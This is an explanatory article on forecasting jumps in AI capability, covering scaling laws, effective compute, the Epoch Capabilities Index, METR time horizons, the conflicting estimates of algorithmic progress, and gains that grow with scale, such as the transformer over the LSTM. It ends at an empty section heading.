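# Forecasting jumps in AI capability when algorithmic advances combine with scaling

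## Scaling laws, effective compute and what counts as a jump

Capability forecasting estimates what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Most forecasters extend the trend line of a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power developers spend on training or the test scores of successive models. This approach has a solid basis because a large AI model's error falls predictably as its developers enlarge the training run. But developers also change how they train models. A new learning method, or two older methods combined for the first time, can put results above the trend line, and some methods bring most of their benefit only in very large training runs. To say that a result is above the line, a forecaster has to know which line to compare it with and what units to measure the distance in.

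### Training compute and the scaling law

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pre-training, the long first phase of its development, the network takes in text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the transformer, the standard design of language model, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

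C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the rule with a full count of operations for six models and found that the two agreed to within about 10 per cent.

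Their paper is better known for its scaling law. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. The error in question is the loss: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over all tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted

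L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the additional loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The parameter term is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, about 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in seven for the right token (as a geometric average). Returns diminish steeply because the exponents are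 small. Halving the parameter term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters and halving the data term takes 12 times as many tokens, so halving both takes about 90 times the compute.

The constants are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original graphs and repeated the fit, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding. The original team's unrounded value for β was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The larger part came from an optimiser that stopped before finding the best fit, as the original team confirmed.

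The revised constants barely change the predicted loss for Chinchilla, from 1.94 to about 1.97, but they matter a great deal for extrapolation. For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and therefore a hundred times the compute, the published constants predict a loss of 1.81 and the revised ones 1.89. The revised fit also has a floor of 1.82, so if it is right, no model can reach 1.81. A forecaster who relied on the first fit would have mistaken an ordinary result for a disappointing one.

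Later research has kept the general form of the Chinchilla scaling law but changed some of its details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its advice to increase model size and training data in proportion, which had replaced an earlier rule favouring model size. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a successor formula that had smaller errors in most extrapolation tests, although in one of the most distant the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32 on the paper's measure. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the law recommends, because the law minimises loss for a fixed training budget and leaves out the savings from running a smaller model afterwards.

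### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A scaling law describes one way of training. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given result. Some researchers prefer the term "software progress", since much of the improvement may lie in the data. To compare such improvements with each other and with scaling, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express each one as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to get the same benefit without the improvement. They compare two models trained on the same compute C, one with the old method (the reference algorithm) and one with the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute at which the reference algorithm would match the second model, and calculate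 the CEG as C′/C.

Suppose, in the Chinchilla example, that better filtering of web text makes every token worth two of the old ones. A model with 70 billion parameters then reaches a loss of 1.94 after 0.7 trillion tokens, using 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The reference algorithm needs 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the same loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2. The gain is the same at any scale, because a filtered token always counts double. On a graph of loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the whole curve shifts left by a factor of two.

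A developer who keeps to the old budget gets a better model instead. With 1.4 trillion filtered tokens, equivalent to 2.8 trillion unfiltered ones, the predicted loss falls to 1.91. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over a stated reference algorithm. In the example it is 2 × 5.9 × 10^23, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The reference algorithm must be stated because the same training run has a different effective compute relative to the methods of 2020 than to those of 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimated in a newsletter essay that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

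The essay also warns that an improvement may not shift the curve in parallel. Multiplying the value of each token, as in the example, gives the same gain at every scale, while raising the exponent β gives a gain that grows with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues urged designers of future methods to aim for a higher β. An algorithm is called scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. The Chinchilla way of dividing a budget between parameters and tokens is one example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts its gain at 1.75 for a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 and at 4 for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. A figure for the gain therefore means little without the amount of compute at which it was measured.

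The compute-equivalent gain from an improvement also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. They put the gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many benchmarks. Many of their estimates are only lower bounds because they relied on published comparisons instead of running experiments. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 at arithmetic and factual questions. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20, but we can't tell from this comparison how much more. Effective compute combines these gains into one number, as if an improvement helped equally with every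 task.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

Another drawback of loss for forecasters is that it measures how well a model predicts text, whereas most people want to know which tasks the model can do. Ordinary benchmarks measure tasks, but within a few years the best models all score near 100 per cent and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Forecasters therefore extrapolate two measures that remain useful across many generations of models.

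The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI compares the difficulty of two benchmarks using the scores of models tested on both. It uses a formula from educational testing, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−s(m − d))), where m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without using compute or release dates. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The same rise in ECI can change scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. A rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected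 score from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25 to 72 per cent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, though Epoch rates the two benchmarks as equally difficult. Barry (2026) introduced the current version of the index, which gives each model a range of plausible values, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. This version cannot fit a perfect score, so Epoch enters 99.9 per cent instead. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

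The time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. The nonprofit METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs a model several times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. For OpenAI's o3 that point was about 110 minutes. Progress is naturally measured in doublings, and the paper found one roughly every seven months since 2019. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human would take, not how long the model works, and the model's chance of success can differ widely between two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI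 Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and never solved another third. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. By spring 2026 the best models had outgrown the task suite, on which measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting the news outlet The Information, gives the new frontier as about one human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

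### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a result well above what the trend fitted to earlier systems predicted for that date or that amount of compute. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a candidate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored a record 174 on the ECI, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch puts the pace of the frontier since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Extrapolating at that pace from o3 (147 in April 2025) or GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) gives 168 or 169 for November 2026, so Claude Fable 5.2 scored roughly five or six points above the trend.

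Whether five or six points is "well above" depends on the noise. Epoch AI gives the early reasoning model o1-mini a 90 per cent interval from 133 to 138, so the excess is somewhat larger than the uncertainty about a single model. Time horizon estimates are noisier, with a historical error of about a factor of two in each direction, and METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. METR (2026) also calculated that other reasonable curve fits lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. A horizon 50 per cent longer than the trend predicted may therefore not be a real departure from it.

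The definition allows predictions based on either date or compute, and the same model can be a jump relative to one but not the other. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fourfold a year, and one developer suddenly uses sixteen times as much as last year's record. Even if the scaling law holds exactly, the resulting model will arrive a year early. That is a jump relative to calendar time, but the result would not surprise anyone who knew how much compute was used. A jump relative to inputs occurs when a developer uses an ordinary amount of compute and a new method produces a far more capable model than that amount had led anyone to expect. For Claude Fable 5.2, the ECI can establish only a jump relative to calendar time, because it does not account for compute.

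*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to manage the risks of very capable AI systems. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and find the flaws before the next. Capabilities could still advance quickly in calendar time, since the inputs themselves might start to grow very fast. Because research effort counts as an input, a learning method that took many researchers several years to develop might produce a jump relative to compute alone but not relative to compute and research effort together. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a jump had occurred.

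Some of the largest departures from a forecast come from a lasting change in slope, with no single striking result. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. A difference of 8 points a year is hard to see in the first few months, but after two years it is 16 points, or more than two and a half years of progress at the slower pace. A forecaster who ignores a one-off jump stays wrong by a constant amount, because later models continue on a line parallel to the old one, whereas the error from ignoring a change in slope keeps growing. The first model above the line looks the same in both cases, so it takes several later models to tell them apart.

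Forecasters often state the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. They divide the excess over the trend by the trend's annual pace, so five or six ECI points at 14 points a year become four or five months. This removes the arbitrary unit and lets them compare a jump on the ECI with one in time horizon, or with jumps in the history of other technologies. However, the result depends on which past period they use to measure the pace. For example, a model with four times the predicted time horizon is two doublings above the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the same jump equals about thirteen, nine or six months of progress.

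Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that calling a model a big leap requires a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows this problem in METR's data, where tasks hardly become more difficult for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and a model could appear to jump across the easier range after a modest improvement.

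Measuring a jump in years avoids part of this objection, but only in retrospect. If a forecaster waits and records how long other developers' models take to match the result, the answer depends only on dates and the models' rank order, so stretching the scale does not change it. When a model has just set a record, no other model has matched it yet, so the forecaster has to estimate its lead by extending the old trend, and that estimate depends on the shape of the scale.

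## How fast algorithms improve, and how that is measured

To project effective compute, a forecaster needs one growth rate for training compute and another for the efficiency of algorithms. Analysts can estimate the growth in compute from the size of models and their training data. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually calculate how much of the improvement in AI systems the growth in compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the compute figures, the test scores or the assumed scaling law therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

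Experiments can avoid much of this problem. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained popular image-recognition models and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen 44-fold. It halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Progress in translation was faster. On an English–French benchmark, a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model to get the same score, a gain of about four times a year.

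Retraining dozens of large language models would cost far too much, so later researchers have mostly worked with models that developers had already released. They do this in two ways.

### A line through the cheapest models

The simpler method measures how the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time. A researcher collects all the models that have reached the score, with the release date and estimated training compute of each, and keeps only those that needed less compute than every earlier model. The researcher then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line to the points. If the line falls by a factor of ten in a year, developers can reach the same score with a tenth of the compute, and the rate of algorithmic progress is 10 times a year. The researcher repeats this for other scores and averages the slopes.

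This method needs no theory of how compute turns into capability, but it needs plenty of data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so two or three releases can determine a trend line. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year, a figure Epoch AI mentions as a warning.

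### A scaling law with the calendar built in

The other method fits a single equation to all the models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that later researchers use as their baseline, starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and lets parameters and training tokens become more valuable over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the model's release date, Y0 a reference date, and a and b are annual growth rates. The effective quantities then replace the real ones in the scaling law:

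L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Of two models with the same size and amount of data, the later one therefore has the lower predicted loss. (The team left out the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and checked that this hardly changed the result.) The fit gives the yearly rate at which the data term shrinks when D stays the same. Dividing that rate by β gives b, and dividing the corresponding rate for the parameter term by α gives a. Since training compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

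The team gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on standard collections of text (WikiText and Penn Treebank) was known or could be measured. It tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models left out of the fit, and the chosen version explained 91 per cent of the variation in the test data. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. That is a gain of roughly 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 times. The switch to the transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 times, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The team found no strong evidence that progress sped up or slowed down over the period.

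The estimates, compounded from 2014 to 2023, imply that better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Developers increased compute about a million-fold over the same years, and the team attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the gain in performance to this scaling. The team also warns that no comparison in its data shows an efficiency gain close to 22,000-fold. Part of the measured rate may come from running existing scale-dependent algorithms with more compute, rather than from new improvements to the algorithms.

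Developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation separates them by treating all models released on the same day as having equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that they choose how much data and compute to use knowing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the largest datasets, the fit attributes to data some of the gains that came from better methods. β then comes out too high, and the rate of progress, which has β in the denominator, comes out too low. But developers with better methods may instead use less data because they can compete without huge datasets, in which case β comes out too low and progress too high.

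Some evidence supports the second possibility. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. If the gap is taken at face value, the study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, and the true halving time is six years instead of eight months. Whitfill treats this only as a first pass, because the two values could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 team attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its sample. In simulations with the study's real dates and dataset sizes, a true rate of 45 per cent a year produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent when better software tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 per cent when it tended to be used with smaller ones (−0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much software quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. Anson Ho,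 a lead author of the 2024 study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI newsletter.

### Estimates from benchmark scores and prices

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss on old text collections with capability scores, which they calculated with an early version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

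C = k ln F + b

Here k is the value of additional compute, and b now stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences in software cannot distort this step, which partly answers Whitfill's objection. The average k was 0.168. Once k is known, b can be calculated from a model's compute and capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, developers would have had to multiply their compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

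The estimate of k rests on only twelve models and varies widely with the model family used. LLaMA 2 alone gives about 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 about 20, a difference the team could not explain, and the full range is 1 to 50. The most capable models are not always the most efficient, and when the team followed the models with the highest b at each date, the central estimate rose from 6 to 9. As a check, the team drew lines through the models that used the least compute in each of ten capability ranges, and got rates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10.

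Higher figures come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used the line method on models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median of the twelve lines fell 16-fold a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement came to about 60. One line fell 30,000-fold. It began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reached the same score with far less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week, so most of the drop must reflect a difference between the two developers. Variation in software quality between companies is therefore a problem for the line method too.

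When a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for progress of this kind. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

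The cost of running models gives a lower figure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Cheaper chips and stronger competition among sellers explain some of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers have little room to mark these up. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

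That is the same number as in the 2024 study, but the agreement means little, because one number measures the compute needed to train a model and the other the cost of using it, and the two can change for different reasons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, makes this point and attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As the large models improve, so do the small ones made from them. As a check on training costs, the post notes that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and that seven years later a small open project called nanochat matched it for $73. The post attributes about a factor of 6 of this drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 comes to slightly less than a doubling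 each year.

Two attempts to combine the evidence into a single rate differ by a factor of four. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gave half the weight to the price data and divided the rest between the 2024 study, a similar one on image recognition, and an estimate that excludes scale-dependent gains and finds almost no progress. The result was an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. In the February 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Ho considered the newer estimates from benchmark scores, which Tadepalli did not include, and meant the figure to cover all of training, not just pre-training.

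### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training an image-recognition model to the level of AlexNet | 1.7 | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training to a given loss on text | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given capability score | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Matching a benchmark score that another model has reached | 16–60 | 2–200 around the author's own estimate of 20 |
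| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model that gets a given benchmark score | 3 | 1.5–6.8 for science questions |
| Tadepalli | Mixture of training and running costs | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training to a given capability | 10 | 2–50 |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing result, while frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models. Catching up is probably easier, because followers know that the result is possible, can often find out how the leader did it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The model they are trying to match may also have used more compute than necessary. The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting when a capability will spread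 to smaller developers, but it would overstate how fast the frontier moves.

Distillation widens the difference because analysts usually count only the compute of the final training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the compute. That counts as a gain of more than 30 times only because the compute used to train BERT is left out. Scher includes distilled models, arguing that later developers will have earlier models to learn from, but a company training the world's most capable model has no better one to learn from. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they knew of, although adding them back changed the estimate only from 6 to 5 times a year. Companies rarely disclose whether they distilled a model, so this small change does not settle how much distillation matters.

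The studies also differ in how they treat post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. The 2024 study leaves it out. The studies based on benchmark scores include its benefits but hardly any of the compute it uses, because developers publish little about that compute. As a result, the improvement appears to require almost no compute. This omission may not matter much for most models in the sample, since Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, but Grok 4 is an exception and the share may grow. An informal estimate from Anthropic puts progress in post-training alone at about 3 times a year. If that is right, and if it multiplies with the 3 times a year from pre-training, the total is 9 times a year, close to Ho's best guess.

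Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, a reasoning model, beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. However, it costs more to run because it produces many more tokens for each answer. Without post-training, the two models were about equally capable. This is rapid progress when measured by training compute alone, but a user who pays by the token might see no gain in efficiency.

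Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than useful ability. To test for this, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which AI companies report results and once from ten on which they do not. The estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher on average, which could easily be chance. With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in training compute. Tuning on that scale could noticeably distort a comparison between an old model and a new one, but it cannot explain the gap between 3 and 60 times a year.

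A single rate may also be the wrong summary, because some abilities improve much faster than others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted a curve to earlier models and checked it against later ones. If efficiency were rising tenfold a year for every ability, the later models should soon have exceeded the curve. On four of six benchmarks they did not, and the error stayed below 2 per cent. In mathematical reasoning, the best attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. The fastest estimates may therefore be more accurate for mathematics than for language models in general.

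### Three times or ten times a year

Algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year compounds to 9-fold over two years, and 10-fold a year compounds to 100-fold. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about 5-fold a year, or 25-fold over two years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Effective compute would then grow 225-fold at the slower rate and 2,500-fold at the faster one. With k at 0.168, this elevenfold difference amounts to 0.4 units of capability. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the two projections differ by about nine months of progress.

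That calculation uses the same k for both rates, but k should differ because each rate has to fit the same past gains in capability. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year rather than 3-fold, effective compute grew faster, so each doubling of it must have added less capability. A forecaster who adjusts k to match will get the same projection from both rates, provided that compute keeps growing 5-fold a year. The projections differ if compute growth slows. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute if they improved 3-fold a year, and 59 per cent if they improved 10-fold. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, capability would therefore rise at about two fifths of its old pace in the first case and three fifths in the second.

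For the spread of existing capabilities, no such adjustment reduces the difference. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. At 10-fold a year it would take 10^24, and at 60-fold, 3 × 10^22. This matters to governments that want to regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, and the documents written for them use very different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a single study from 2024, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. To keep covering the same capabilities, a regulator would have to lower the threshold 9-fold within two years if the rate is 3 times a year, and 3,600-fold if it is 60.

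## Algorithms whose benefit grows with compute

A forecaster who multiplies the growth of training compute by a yearly rate of algorithmic progress assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. This assumption is false for algorithms whose benefit depends on scale. With these algorithms, part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute, so a forecast that treats the two as independent will be wrong once compute grows faster or slower than before.

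### Why a steeper scaling law gives a growing gain

The reducible loss is the part of a model's loss above the floor E. It falls as a power of training compute C if the developer balances parameters and data well. Suppose it equals aC^−p for an old method and bC^−q for a new one. On a graph with logarithmic scales, both are straight lines, where a and b set the heights and p and q set the steepness. If p equals q, the lines are parallel and the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every level of compute. If q is greater than p, the new method's line is steeper, so the horizontal distance between the lines, which represents the gain, grows with compute.

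To calculate the gain, give the old method a budget C. The new method reaches the same loss with a different budget, C_new:

b × C_new^−q = a × C^−p

Solving for C_new gives (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q). The gain is C divided by C_new:

gain = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

Since p is smaller than q, the exponent 1 − p/q is positive, and the gain grows with C.

The calculation can also start from a budget C for the new method. The old method would then need (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p) to match it, so

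gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

Both formulas describe the same two lines but give different numbers for the same C. Once the new method is ahead, its result at C is better, and the old method has to go further along its flatter line to match it. A regulator who wants to know how little compute someone would now need to reproduce an old model should start from the old model's budget. To estimate how much a new method adds to this year's largest training run, a forecaster should start from that run's budget, as Davidson and colleagues do in defining compute-equivalent gain.

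### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The best measurements of such a pair of lines come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT. They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain up to 2023 that the 2024 study of language models had estimated. In ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they first replaced the activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimiser with older versions. Most of these changes accounted for less than a factor of two, and together they accounted for less than a factor of ten. Published estimates for improvements the team could not test, such as better data, added less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

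To look for gains that grow with scale, the team then compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly. The team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each design. It set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The reducible loss was 39.7 × C^−0.067 for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, where C is training compute in FLOP.

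To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gain is about 77-fold. Putting the published constants into the two formulas shows how the gain develops:

| Budget C (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has budget C | Gain if the transformer has budget C |
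|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 14 | 37 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

The gain grows 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's. Very little of the table lies within the range of the experiments. The team trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so by the rule C = 6ND the largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the largest LSTM about 10^17. Even the 29-fold gain seems to require some extrapolation, because the fitted line implies that the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach 2.5.

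The later improvements to the transformer, by contrast, barely changed the slope. The team built a "retro" version with four components put back to roughly their 2017 state, and its line was almost parallel to the modern one, with an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093. The team treats the gain from these improvements as constant, but if the small difference in exponents is real, the gain would grow from 1.1-fold at 10^16 FLOP to 2-fold at 10^22. Changing the optimiser also had little effect on the slope.

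### A budget rule that failed at large scale

A gain can grow with compute even without a steeper exponent. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute (C) on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27. The Chinchilla scaling law later showed that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla law is correct, calculated the loss under each rule, and converted the difference into compute.

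At 10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan rule prescribes a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, prescribes about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Training this way would match the Kaplan model's loss with a seventh of the compute. The two rules nearly agree at smaller budgets. According to the Chinchilla formula, following it instead of the Kaplan rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22.

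The Kaplan rule went wrong partly because it was derived from small models, where the error makes almost no difference. The estimate of the gain is uncertain because it uses the Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and because for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers followed.

### The reconstructed total

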